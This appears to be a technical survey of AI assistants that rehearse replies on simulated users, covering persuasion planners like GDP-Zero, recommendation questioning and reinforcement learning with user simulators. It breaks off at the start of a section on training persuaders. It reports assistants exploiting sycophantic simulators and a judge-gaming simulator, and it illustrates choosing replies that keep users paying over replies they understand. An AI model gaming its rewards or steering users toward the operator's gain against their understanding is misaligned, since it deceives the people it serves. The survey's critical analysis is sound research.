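# AI assistants that rehearse conversations on simulated copies of their users

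## What it means to rehearse on a simulated user

An AI assistant, or the company behind it, rehearses on a simulated user when it tries out a message on a computer model of the reader before a real reader sees it. The model predicts how the reader would react, and the predictions help decide what the assistant says or learns to say. The idea long predates chatbots. Engineers were training spoken dialogue systems on artificial callers in the 2000s. Those callers could discuss only bars and restaurants in one town, whereas current simulated users can discuss almost anything, and developers can model them on a named person.

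A language model is a program that writes text a fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from the probabilities it assigns to what could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers have trained further to answer requests. A language model can also write the user's side of the conversation, and one that does so is called a user simulator. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) defines a user simulator as a function that takes the conversation so far and returns a probability distribution over the user's possible replies. The simplest version is an ordinary assistant that is told to play a user and given a brief for the role. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the contents of such briefs into tasks (book a flight), requirements (add a checked bag), preferences (the cheapest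 fare), facts about the user (including mood), and rules of conduct (such as giving away little about oneself).

Some simulators represent users in general, while others work from a persona, a description of a type of person, such as a night-shift nurse who is short of time and wary of subscriptions. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) draw their personas from a scheme of 1,290 attributes and discard contradictory combinations, such as someone who lives alone in a household of several people. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular person, which developers build from that person's interviews, survey answers or messages. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who are you?* that the term comes from design and manufacturing. Their own twin simulates one of the paper's authors and draws on ten years of personal messages. No set of inputs captures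 a whole person, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as "by design a lossy representation" and requires only enough fidelity, or closeness between the twin's answers and the person's, for the answers to be useful.

### The general formula

Every form of rehearsal approximates the same calculation. Write *h* for the conversation so far, *a* for a candidate reply from a set *A*, and *r* for a possible reaction. The user model *M* gives each reaction a probability, and the objective *V* gives it a score. The reply to send is

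$$a^{*}=\underset{a\in A}{\mathrm{argmax}}\ \sum_{r} M(r\mid h,a)\,V(h,a,r).$$

For each candidate, the assistant multiplies the score of every possible reaction by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the candidate with the highest total. The reaction may be a single message or, as in Wu and colleagues' version, the rest of the conversation.

*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published counterpart, and it shows why the probabilities of different reactions matter. Suppose a buyer would accept a price of $90 with probability 0.6 and a price of $80 with probability 0.9. The seller should ask $80, because the expected revenue is $72, compared with $54 at the higher price. A model that predicts only the most likely reaction would expect the buyer to accept either price, so a seller relying on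 it would ask $90. To teach a small language model to forecast these probabilities, Pham and colleagues froze simulated conversations at a decision point, played the same move 50 times, and grouped the replies. The trained model then predicts the groups, their probabilities and their values in one step, without rerunning the conversation.

In an example with invented figures, a user asks a subscription service's assistant how to cancel. Reply A leads with a discount and mentions cancellation at the end. Reply B lists the ways to pause, downgrade or cancel, with the cost of each. The assistant tests both replies many times on a simulated user. For the outcome "keeps paying", A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.41. For "understands the options", A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.88. The formula selects A if the objective is payment and B if it is understanding, even though the candidate replies, the simulated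 user and the predicted reactions are the same in both cases.

A company that cares about both outcomes might give payment a weight *w* and understanding a weight 1 − *w*. Reply A then scores 0.50 + 0.12*w* and reply B scores 0.88 − 0.47*w*, so B scores higher until *w* passes roughly 0.64. With equal weights, B scores 0.645 and A scores 0.56. A company could also rule out any reply with predicted understanding below 0.8, which would leave only B, whatever the weight. Pham and colleagues' system allows for both kinds of rule, because it reports measures such as revenue and privacy cost separately and doesn't weigh them until the moment of choice.

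A more faithful user model therefore makes the assistant better at whatever *V* rewards, which may or may not benefit the user. One of Pham and colleagues' tests comes close to demonstrating this. Language models played customers and businesses in simulated negotiations, and the researchers had the same forecasting model advise customers in some and businesses in others. On each side, it produced the best average result of any method they tried. Customers averaged a utility of 273 with its advice and 180 without it.

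In the subscription example, payment is also easier to score than understanding, because it appears in a billing record. Someone or something has to judge whether the user understood, and current research usually uses another language model to judge qualities like this. Wu and colleagues use one to rate how engaging a conversation is, then add a score for completing the user's task and subtract a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. This objective favors the user, but the same method would work equally well with one that didn't.

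### Three places where rehearsal happens

Rehearsal can take place in training, before the assistant talks to any real users. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) give the simulator an intent from a real conversation, such as making a text more concise. The assistant does not see the intent and has to work it out over up to five rounds of messages. Two other language models that know the intent then grade the assistant's performance from 0 to 10, and the average grade is the reward. In reinforcement learning terms, the simulated user is the environment's transition function, which turns the current state of the conversation into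 the next one. Suh and colleagues warn that a language model playing a user tends to be predictable, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed, so an assistant may learn to handle a kind of user that is rare in practice.

Much ordinary training also uses reinforcement learning, but it scores each reply by itself, whereas Wu and colleagues score a reply by the simulated conversation that follows it. For example, an assistant trained the ordinary way may respond to a request for help with an article by simply writing a conclusion, but under their method it may do better to ask first whether the conclusion should keep the tone of the introduction. After training, the assistant keeps the habits it learned and can talk to real users without running the simulator.

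In a live conversation, rehearsal happens between the user's message and the assistant's reply. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that writes a draft, predicts what the user would say to it, and revises until the predicted user sounds satisfied or the assistant reaches a limit on revisions. In one example, the assistant predicts a complaint about a weak section on Ultron, a film villain, and fixes the section before the user sees the draft. The user never sees the discarded drafts or the predictions. Zeng and colleagues note that if the assistant lacks something only the user knows, a predicted reply is a guess, and the assistant should ask the user. Their objective is success at the task minus a small penalty for the user's effort.

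The same procedure works between adversaries. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a language model in a negotiation receives five candidate messages. For each one, it is told to imagine every later round for both players until they reach a deal, fail to reach one, or run out of turns. It then scores each message. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the general pattern "propose–simulate–score". More elaborate versions search a branching tree of possible futures.

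Organisations can also rehearse by pre-testing messages on simulated audiences, and here a person usually makes the final choice. Zhu and colleagues assemble a cohort of personas to match the intended audience, show it a stimulus (such as an advertisement, a price plan or a sign-up page), and compare the responses across versions or cohorts. In one of their twelve cases with industry partners, about 98% of the simulated customers thought a subscription's cheaper introductory offer was a good deal, but only about 51% would subscribe, and the rest mostly objected to the recurring payment. Zhu and colleagues took this as a reason to test the renewal terms next. They present all their results as hypotheses for studies with people and do not claim to have predicted real behaviour.

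The established alternative is the A/B test, in which a company shows two versions to two random groups of real customers. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Łajewska, 2026), a study from Amazon, builds personas from months of anonymised behaviour to predict which version would win, so that a team could drop weak designs before any customer sees them. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) checks simulated readers against old experiments with real readers, using headlines from the website Upworthy. Cost is unlikely to prevent the practice, because the method in *MetaPersona* (2026) builds personas for less than 50 cents per task, however large the simulated population. *MetaPersona* also warns that realistic synthetic audiences "could be used to optimize persuasive messaging".

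### From agendas to prompted models

The first user simulators, in the late 1990s, were simple statistical models. One early design, described in *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016), predicted the user's next move from the system's last move alone, so the simulated user had no memory and soon stopped making sense. In 2007 Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, gave the simulated user a goal and an agenda. The goal might be to find a central bar that serves beer and get its name, address and phone number. The agenda was a stack of things still to say, with the most urgent on top. If the system offered a wine bar and asked about price, a correction ("No, beer please!") went on top of the stack and the answer about price waited underneath. According to *User Simulation for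 Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), later writers often mislabel this method as rule-based, when it is a probabilistic framework whose settings developers can fix by hand or learn from data. The dialogue system earned 20 points for completing a task, lost one point per turn, and practised on some 60,000 simulated dialogues. Forty people then tried it, and it found them a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations.

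Neural networks that could take in the whole history of a dialogue followed in 2016, and then prompted language models, which needed no special training and could talk about any subject. Prompted models write more polished messages than real users do, so some researchers have gone back to training simulators on what real users type. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) count a simulated conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the user's brief, ends properly, avoids some basic errors and is classified as human by at least one of three automatic detectors. Their own simulator, UserLM-2.0, produces valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best previously released simulator and 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong general assistant instructed to play a user. Real conversations pass only 80.2% of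 the time, so the test is somewhat strict, but UserLM-2.0 still falls well short of that rate.

### What does not count as rehearsal

An assistant rehearses on a simulated user when it uses stored notes and old messages to predict how the user would react to a candidate reply, and lets that prediction influence what it says. Many assistants store preferences, such as that a user is vegetarian or likes short answers, which they can follow without predicting the user's reaction. Wellyanto and colleagues make a related distinction between personalized agents, which are tools fitted to their owner, and personal agents, which replicate the owner's voice and reasoning. A personalized agent can easily become a personal one, because the notes and messages used to tailor it can also be used to build a simulated copy of the user.

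Developers often evaluate an assistant by running it against simulated users. This counts as rehearsal if they use the scores to decide which version of the assistant will talk to customers, but not if they only publish the scores.

People also use chatbots to rehearse their own conversations. Someone who dreads asking for a raise can try different openings on a chatbot playing the manager. This works much like an assistant's rehearsal, since the user tests possible messages on a simulated listener and then chooses what to say. But here the user picks the objective and sees every simulated reaction, and the simulated person is the manager rather than the user.

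## Algorithms that simulate the user's next replies

An assistant that looks one reaction ahead can test each candidate reply. Looking several turns ahead is harder because the possible conversations multiply. With seven kinds of move, five turns allow 7⁵ = 16,807 sequences, and the user could answer each move in any number of ways. Lookahead planners therefore simulate only a sample of these conversations and use the early results to decide where to simulate next. Most use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The branches of the tree are possible moves, and the search runs most of its simulations on branches that have scored well so far.

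### How GDP-Zero plans a reply

*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) applied this method to a chatbot that asks people to donate to Save the Children. Later planners borrow the design of its planner, GDP-Zero. Earlier systems needed training on conversations that people had labelled move by move, and such labels are a poor guide because persuaders use different strategies. When Yu and colleagues trained models to predict a human persuader's next move, the best accuracy was 25%. GDP-Zero needs no training. It prompts one language model, the April 2023 version of ChatGPT, to play the persuader and the user and to judge progress.

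The planner chooses among seven kinds of move, including a logical appeal, an emotional appeal and a direct request for a donation. Before each real reply, it runs a fixed number of simulations, each with four stages: selection, expansion, evaluation and backpropagation.

In selection, the program starts from the current point in the conversation and follows the tree downwards. At each step it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

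$$Q(s,a)+c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{b}N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

*s* is the point in the tree, *Q* is the average score of the simulations that made this move, and *N* is the number of those simulations, or visits. The sum covers all the moves available at that point. The second term is larger for moves with fewer visits, and the constant *c* sets its weight. Suppose *c* is 1, move A averages 0.70 after two visits, and move B averages 0.60 after one. The formula gives A 0.70 + √3/3 = 1.28 and B 0.60 + √3/2 = 1.47. The search tries B next, despite its lower average, because there is less evidence about it. For each move on the path, ChatGPT writes the persuader's line and then the user's answer, which it labels with one of five reactions ranging from refusal to donation.

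Expansion begins when the program reaches a point with no simulated continuation. It prompts ChatGPT 15 times for the kind of move that should come next, adds one to the count for each kind, and turns the counts into probabilities. A kind of move that never appears in the answers therefore still has a probability of 1 in 22. The formula above leaves these probabilities out. The usual version of the method multiplies the second term by them, so the search tries likelier moves sooner.

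To evaluate a simulated conversation, the program adds a question to the end: "Would you be interested in donating to Save the Children?" ChatGPT answers ten times as the user. A donation counts as 1, a positive reaction as 0.5, a neutral one as 0, a negative one as −0.5 and a refusal as −1. The average of the ten scores is the simulation's value *v*. For example, four donations, three positive reactions, two neutral ones and one negative one give a *v* of 0.50.

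Backpropagation carries the value back up the path and updates every move on it:

$$N\leftarrow N+1,\qquad Q\leftarrow Q+\frac{v-Q}{N}.$$

The second rule is a running average. If the new simulation of move B has a value of 0.30, B's average falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Both moves now have two visits. The formula gives 1.37 for A and 1.12 for B, so the next simulation follows A.

After the simulations, the planner picks the move with the most visits. It then compares the lines that ChatGPT wrote for that move and sends the real user the one whose simulated conversations scored best.

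A Go program can store positions in its tree because a move always leads to the same position, whereas a user may answer the same appeal in many ways. If the program stored one untypical answer, such as sudden enthusiasm from a sceptic, every later simulation on that branch would build on it. GDP-Zero's tree therefore stores only the sequence of moves, and ChatGPT writes the words again on each pass until a point in the tree has three versions of the conversation. After that, the program picks one of the three at random. When Yu and colleagues stored only one version, the share of comparisons in which ChatGPT's planned replies beat the human persuaders' replies fell from 91.1% to 88.1%. With Codex, another OpenAI model, it fell from 45.5% to 39.2%.

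### How well GDP-Zero worked

Yu and colleagues first tested the planner on 154 turns from 20 recorded conversations about the charity. For each turn, they used ChatGPT to judge which reply was more likely to win a donation, the one produced with planning or the one produced without it.

| Simulations per reply | Time per reply | Planned reply preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 seconds | 50.65% |
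| 10 | 36 seconds | 50.86% |
| 20 | 75 seconds | 53.24% |
| 50 | 740 seconds | 59.32% |

With ten or fewer simulations, planning made almost no difference. Running more simulations helped, but so did giving untried moves a starting value of 0.25 instead of 0, which took no extra time. With that change, the rate reached 57.79% with only ten simulations. At a starting value of 0.5, it dropped back to 53.03%, so some of this variation may be chance.

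ChatGPT was also a biased judge. When it compared two identical replies, it chose the first 95.45% of the time, so the researchers randomised the order. It tended to choose longer replies too. It chose the planned reply in 70.59% of comparisons when the user had just reacted negatively, and in 59.26% when the user had reacted positively. By this measure, rehearsal helped more with people who were reluctant to give, which matters for the ethics of such planners.

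The researchers then paid online workers to talk to one of three chatbots and rate it. They collected 40 responses for GDP-Zero, 35 for ChatGPT without planning, and 36 for RAP, an earlier system that follows rules drawn from expert knowledge. They limited GDP-Zero to ten simulations per reply to keep the wait to about 35 seconds, so the workers used a different version from the one that scored 59.32%. Users rated GDP-Zero 4.38 out of 5 for being convincing, compared with 4.10 for ChatGPT and 4.11 for RAP. They also found it less manipulative, rating it 2.29 against 2.96 for ChatGPT and 2.64 for RAP. GDP-Zero asked for money less often in the first five turns and more often later, which may have made it seem less pushy.

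Samples of this size can detect only large differences. Yu and colleagues mark both results as significant at the 1% level, but the evidence seems weaker than that, judging by their averages and standard deviations. GDP-Zero's lead over ChatGPT in convincingness is 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.16, and the gap in manipulativeness is 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.31. The best-supported gap is in whether users felt that the chatbot had increased their intention to donate, at 0.53 with a standard error of 0.19. The probability of donating was 0.79 with GDP-Zero and 0.73 with ChatGPT, but the margin of error on the difference is about 0.17, so planning could have made donations less likely.

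The results also exclude nearly half of the original 216 participants, who did not finish or failed the quality checks. If the slow replies drove away impatient people, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the chatbot they talked to.

Larger samples would not solve the problem that the ratings come from the people the chatbot was trying to persuade. Someone who has been manipulated may not notice, so an honest chatbot and a skilfully dishonest one could both receive low manipulativeness scores. People who have just agreed to give money also have a reason to believe the arguments were good. The ratings do show that users did not find the planned conversation unpleasant.

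### Modelling beliefs and concerns

GDP-Zero has no information about its user beyond the conversation. An earlier planner, described in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021), started with much more information and ran a similar tree search without a language model. Its chatbot discussed whether British universities should keep charging students £9,000 a year, always arguing against the participant's view. The researchers wrote 146 arguments and recorded which ones counter which. Participants chose their objections from a menu.

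The user model covers a person's beliefs and concerns. Beliefs are how strongly the person accepts each argument, and concerns are what matters to them, such as student finances or the quality of education. Groups of 80 people rated the arguments, and the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each argument's ratings. Another 110 people ranked the concerns and took a short personality test. The researchers used these answers to train a program to predict a new participant's ranking from personality, age and similar facts.

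The planner simulates a reply by sampling the person's belief in each possible objection from that objection's distribution and keeping the objections with a belief above 0.5. It ranks these by belief and by the person's concerns, then picks at random how many the person will voice, because people often keep objections to themselves. The planner also tracks how belief changes during the conversation. In one example, belief in an argument falls from 0.80 to 0.32 after an objection and rises to 0.71 when the chatbot answers it. The score of a simulated conversation is the final belief in the chatbot's position multiplied by a measure of how well the chatbot's arguments matched the person's concerns, so a belief of 0.8 and a match of 0.75 give a score of 0.60.

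In the trial, 126 people talked to this planner and 119 to a chatbot that picked its counterarguments at random. On a scale from −3 to 3, beliefs changed by an average of 0.162 with the planner and 0.139 with the random chatbot. Hadoux and colleagues found a statistically significant change only in the planner's group and concluded that tailoring helps, though they call the gains modest. However, significance in only one group does not establish that the groups differ, and their averages are only 0.023 apart.

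The planner also answered every objection in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for the random chatbot, so any advantage could have come from thoroughness. Among conversations in which every objection was answered, the random chatbot had the larger average change, 0.203 compared with 0.165. The trial is therefore weak evidence that modelling beliefs and concerns makes a chatbot more persuasive.

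### Searching only when the choice is unclear

Many turns of a conversation do not need a search. In *Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a small, fast model gives each possible move a probability. If the top two probabilities differ by more than a set threshold, the assistant makes the top move at once. Otherwise it runs a tree search like GDP-Zero's. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.15 would lead to an immediate reply, and 0.35 and 0.30 would trigger a search. The design is called dual-process planning, after the psychological theory that people switch between quick intuition and slow analysis.

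In simulated conversations about emotional problems, the fast model alone succeeded 90.0% of the time. The rate rose to 96.9% when the search chose about half of the moves and to 99.2% when it chose all of them. In simulated language tutoring, success peaked at 98.2% when the search chose half of the moves and fell to 97.4% when it chose all of them. He et al. attribute the drop to "overthinking", but there were only 113 test conversations, so the drop represents just one additional failure.

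A third task, in which the assistant played a buyer haggling over the price of second-hand goods, shows why the search's objective must be chosen carefully. Using the search for every move raised the share of conversations that ended in a deal from 74.5% to 97.3%, but the buyer's average benefit fell from 0.41 to 0.27 on the study's scale. The researchers suggest that the search led the assistant to compromise too readily because a simulation ended as soon as the buyer's benefit passed a preset threshold.

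The success rates also depend on a questionable critic. The same version of ChatGPT played the assistant, the user and the critic, and He and colleagues found that it often judged a patient's problem solved too early. With full search, the emotional support conversations lasted an average of 2.13 turns, which they call "clearly unrealistic". Because the search favors replies that the critic scores highly, it also favors replies that the critic mistakenly scores too highly, so the 99.2% success rate is probably an overestimate. Three people compared replies from 50 of these conversations, but those replies came from the fast model, so the comparison does not confirm the gains from searching.

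### Guessing what the user thinks

When a language model writes a simulated user's replies, the user's motives are usually left implicit. Some newer planners write down a guess about those motives before writing the reply. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others believe, want and feel "theory of mind".

In *ToM-agent* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an agent keeps several guesses about its partner's beliefs, desires and intentions, each with a level of confidence. It uses the most likely guess to predict the partner's next reply, then scores the prediction from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the real reply. It also generates the reply it would have predicted if that guess were wrong, and compares this with the real reply before updating its guesses. GDP-Zero doesn't compare its predictions with the user's real replies, so unexpected replies affect its simulations only by being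 added to the record of the conversation. Yang and colleagues tested their method on conversations between language models.

A persuasive agent in *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) estimates how much the listener desires the proposed outcome and then infers what the listener believes about it, using similar past conversations as a guide. Another language model checks these guesses against a known answer. It gives full marks only if a guess matches both the listener's favourable and unfavourable beliefs, and half marks if the guess mentions both but gets some of the reasons wrong.

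*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses lookahead to train a model to guess what people are thinking and choose what to say. In its example, two friends on a camping trip have one blanket, and one of them wants to keep it. The model writes two descriptions of what the friends are thinking and two possible lines for each description. For each of the four combinations, language models continue the conversation for up to four turns, and another model scores how far each friend achieved their goal, from 0 to 10. The researchers keep the combinations in which the two friends' scores average at least 9, or the best one if none reaches 9, and train the model to produce similar descriptions and lines. Averaging the scores favours compromise, whereas GDP-Zero's score counts only donations.

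On a set of hard social scenarios, a model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, scored 5.26 out of 10 for achieving goals before training and 6.32 after. Telling the untrained model to describe the mental states before speaking raised its score to 5.86, so more than half of the gain came from an instruction that needs no simulation. Language models played both sides of these conversations and scored them.

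Hwang and colleagues select the descriptions of a person's state of mind that lead to successful conversations, without trying to recover the true one. A false description could therefore be selected if it happened to produce an effective line. This would be a serious flaw in an assistant that explains its reasoning to users or keeps notes on them.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compares ways of training a model to predict what a person will say next. When the model was rewarded for predictions that a language model judged to be good, it learned to exploit flaws in the judging to score higher, and its predictions did not become more human. Training it to assign a higher probability to what people actually said improved its predictions. This second method could also produce a model of one person, given enough of their conversations.

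These planners all assume that a persuader benefits from modelling the listener's mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) disputes this assumption, which trials with people can test.

### Choosing a question for the user's benefit

Lookahead can also help an assistant find out what a user wants. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal*, built a planner called CUP for recommending films and products. It starts with a list of candidate items and gives each one a probability of being what the user wants. A language model proposes questions with a few answer options, and the planner calculates how much each question should reduce the uncertainty:

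$$\text{gain}(a)=H(b)-\sum_{o}p(o\mid a)\,H(b\mid o).$$

*H* is entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities *b* are spread over the items, and *o* is a possible answer to question *a*. With eight equally likely films, entropy is 3 bits. A question that splits them four and four, perhaps whether the user wants a comedy, reduces entropy by 1 bit whichever answer the user gives. A question that separates one film from the other seven reduces it by only 0.54 bits on average.

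CUP runs a tree search over sequences of questions because each answer determines which questions will be useful later, so the question with the largest immediate gain is not always the best one to ask next. The simulated user is very simple. The program supposes that the user wants a certain film and looks up that film's details to answer each question. A correct recommendation earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5. Every turn deducts 0.1, and reducing uncertainty earns a small bonus. This scoring suits a user who wants the right item quickly.

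In the film test, the assistant had five turns to find the right title among 300. With a small language model, CUP succeeded in 89.8% of conversations, compared with 67.3% for the best rival planner and 32.7% for the same language model without a planner. Choosing questions at random gave 52.0%, and choosing the question with the largest immediate gain gave 76.5%, so looking further ahead added about 13 points. Ling and colleagues kept the planner's simulated user separate from the one in the test, which a different language model played. The result is therefore more trustworthy than if the same simulated user had served for both planning and testing. But the test users were still simulated, and the right film was always on the list, which a real shop cannot guarantee.

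Tree search can also choose which of several language models should answer the next turn, as in *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026). The search simulates the rest of the conversation with an artificial user, so it can reject a model that would give a good answer now but lead to a worse conversation later.

### The cost of rehearsing live

Live rehearsal makes the user wait, mostly because the language model has to run many times. Each GDP-Zero simulation needs up to 25 short outputs to suggest the next moves and question the simulated user, so 50 simulations can need 1,250, not counting the conversations themselves. Running simulations in parallel or using a faster model shortens the wait, but the extra text still costs money.

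He and colleagues count three language model calls for a turn that uses their fast model, one each for the assistant's line, the simulated user's answer and the critic's verdict. A turn that uses the search may need 30. In their emotional support test, however, using the search for every turn shortened the conversations so much that the total number of calls fell, although the overeager critic was probably responsible for some of this.

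Simulating a simpler user takes much less computation. Hadoux and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per turn, and participants waited between half a second and five seconds for a reply, including network time. They chose 1,000 because people lose interest when they have to wait. CUP runs 50 search steps per turn without calling a language model during the search, so a longer search adds no such calls. It needs a language model mainly to propose the questions and to word the one it chooses. In exchange for their speed, both planners handle only a narrow range of conversation, either 146 prepared arguments or a catalogue of items with known features.

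Developers can also run the compute-intensive simulations in advance. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm that writes *N* candidate replies at each turn, continues each one for up to *K* simulated messages, and has an evaluator score the results. With four candidates, each continued for four messages, one turn takes 24 calls (4 to write the candidates, 16 to simulate the messages and 4 to evaluate the results). The algorithm uses the scores to build training data, so the developer makes these calls only once, as with Hwang and colleagues' simulations.

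## Training experiments with simulated users

In reinforcement learning with a simulated user, the assistant and the simulator generate a batch of conversations, the training algorithm uses the conversations' scores to update the assistant, and the process repeats with the updated assistant.

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It runs several conversations from the same starting point and compares each conversation's reward *R* with the rest of the group:

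$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{\sigma_R}.$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If four conversations score 8, 6, 5 and 5, their values of *A* are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The algorithm makes the assistant's words in the first conversation more probable and its words in the last two less probable. It leaves the simulator unchanged. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran 128 conversations at each of 100 training steps, or 12,800 in all.

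The finished assistant no longer needs the simulator, because what it learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine which words it produces. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user only during training. The simulated user writes a private thought before each message, and a coaching model turns these thoughts into notes on how the assistant could have replied better. Training then puts more emphasis on the words that the notes make more probable. The finished assistant receives only the ordinary conversation, so someone inspecting it in use would not find a user model running.

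### Letting the simulated user give the marks

Suh and colleagues use separate language models to grade each conversation. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, by Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), the simulated user does the grading. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. To create training examples, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer such assessments for 238,636 turns of real conversations with ChatGPT. According to Gemini's assessments, users criticised the assistant in 14% of turns and praised it in 1%.

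The simulated user's ratings worked about as well as an outside judge's as a reward and needed less than half the computation. The researchers tested the trained assistants on WildBench, which checks replies to 1,024 real requests against lists of requirements. A small assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 41.1% after training with the judge's ratings and 41.4% after training with the simulated user's. Training with an ordinary language model told to play the user brought the same assistant to about 40%, so most of the gain came from the practice and little from the simulator's realism.

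The simulated ratings are a weak substitute for real ones. In 909 conversations that people had rated themselves, the smallest simulator's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size.

### Whether real people notice the difference

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user. The other was the same model after further training on what real users typed in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. To test the trained assistants, they had 283 people each write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two assistants. Each person took at least five turns and chose the better of two replies at every turn.

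People chose the assistant trained on the role-playing simulator over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable difference. They chose the assistant trained on the learned simulator over the untrained one 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%), and over the one trained on the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time. This lead is modest, but it came entirely from the choice of simulator. Participants often described the winning assistant as more personal and engaged, though some found it too long-winded for short pieces.

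Making the role-playing simulator more realistic helped somewhat. On WildBench, the assistant met 53.6% of the requirements after training with the plain version, 56.6% when simulated conversations opened with a real user's message, and 57.7% when the simulator had a persona, such as an impatient user. After training with the learned simulator, it met 61.5%. Using a larger model to play the user brought no significant gain. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person. Enlarging the learned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters, however, raised the result from 60.7% to 64.8%. The learned simulator helped most with open-ended work such as creative writing and made no significant difference in maths or coding.

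### Learning the simulator's quirks

An assistant can earn a higher score by serving the user better or by exploiting the quirks of one simulator. To tell these apart, Suh and colleagues tested each assistant against simulators not used in its training. One was a second learned simulator, built from conversations with other assistants in a later period. Scores from simulated conversations are out of 100.

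| Assistant's training | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with second learned simulator | People preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Learned simulator | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-playing simulator, so a developer who tested only with the simulator used in training would have missed the difference that people noticed.

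*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how assistants learn to exploit simulated users. A sycophantic simulator may accept and compliment a badly flawed edit that a real user would reject. Simulators that know the right answer may also give it away too early. The assistant then learns to rely on easy approval or leaked answers, which real users would not supply.

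Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the assistant's expected total reward with real users, $J_{\text{real}}$, can differ from its reward in simulation:

$$|J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i.$$

*H* is the number of turns, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per turn, and $\delta_i$ measures how much the simulator's replies at turn *i* differ from those of real users. Early errors add more to the sum because every later turn builds on them. If the error is *δ* at every turn, the sum is 15*δ* for five turns and 55*δ* for ten. This is a worst case, and the actual gap may be much smaller.

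In the document-editing test, practice with an ordinary prompted simulator lowered the assistant's score for matching the target text from 32.2 to 26.1 and made it write about 60% more. When the researchers first trained the simulator on example dialogues, a step they call alignment, the score rose to 34.6. In maths tutoring, even the ordinary simulator raised accuracy, from 82.3% to 89.3%, and the aligned one raised it to 91.5%.

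These numbers are weaker evidence for aligning the simulator than they appear. Training on fixed transcripts, without any simulator, gave an editing score of 33.8, within the margin of error of 34.6. The aligned simulator's example dialogues came from a much larger language model playing the user, although Wang and colleagues present the simulator as grounded in human behaviour. The test users were simulated too. The experiment does show that a bad simulator can damage an assistant and that a better one can prevent this.

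Phan and colleagues tried to make simulated users as difficult as real ones. They had found that an agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of tasks on a standard test with real users, but 82% to 84% when leading language models played the users. They trained their own simulator, MIMESIS, on human conversations and on people's reports of what they were thinking as they chatted. They also trained it in 13 realistic behaviours, including keeping some criteria secret, gradually changing the requirements and failing to answer the assistant's questions.

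They then trained one assistant with MIMESIS playing the user and another with GPT-5.5, and tested both in eight kinds of task with nine simulators that neither had trained with. The assistant trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1, so it is unlikely to have merely learned the quirks of MIMESIS. Adding the coaching notes raised the average to 31.1.

However, all nine test users were language models, and gains with simulated users may not carry over to people. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the role-play-trained assistant gained between 12 and 20 points with four simulators not used in its training, yet people liked it no better than the untrained one. Language models may share habits that people lack, and an assistant could exploit those habits in all nine test users.

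### Training a persuader

The same loop can train an assistant to change someone's mind. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained small language models to argue for claims from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The models tried to persuade another language model, which the researchers told to disagree at first.

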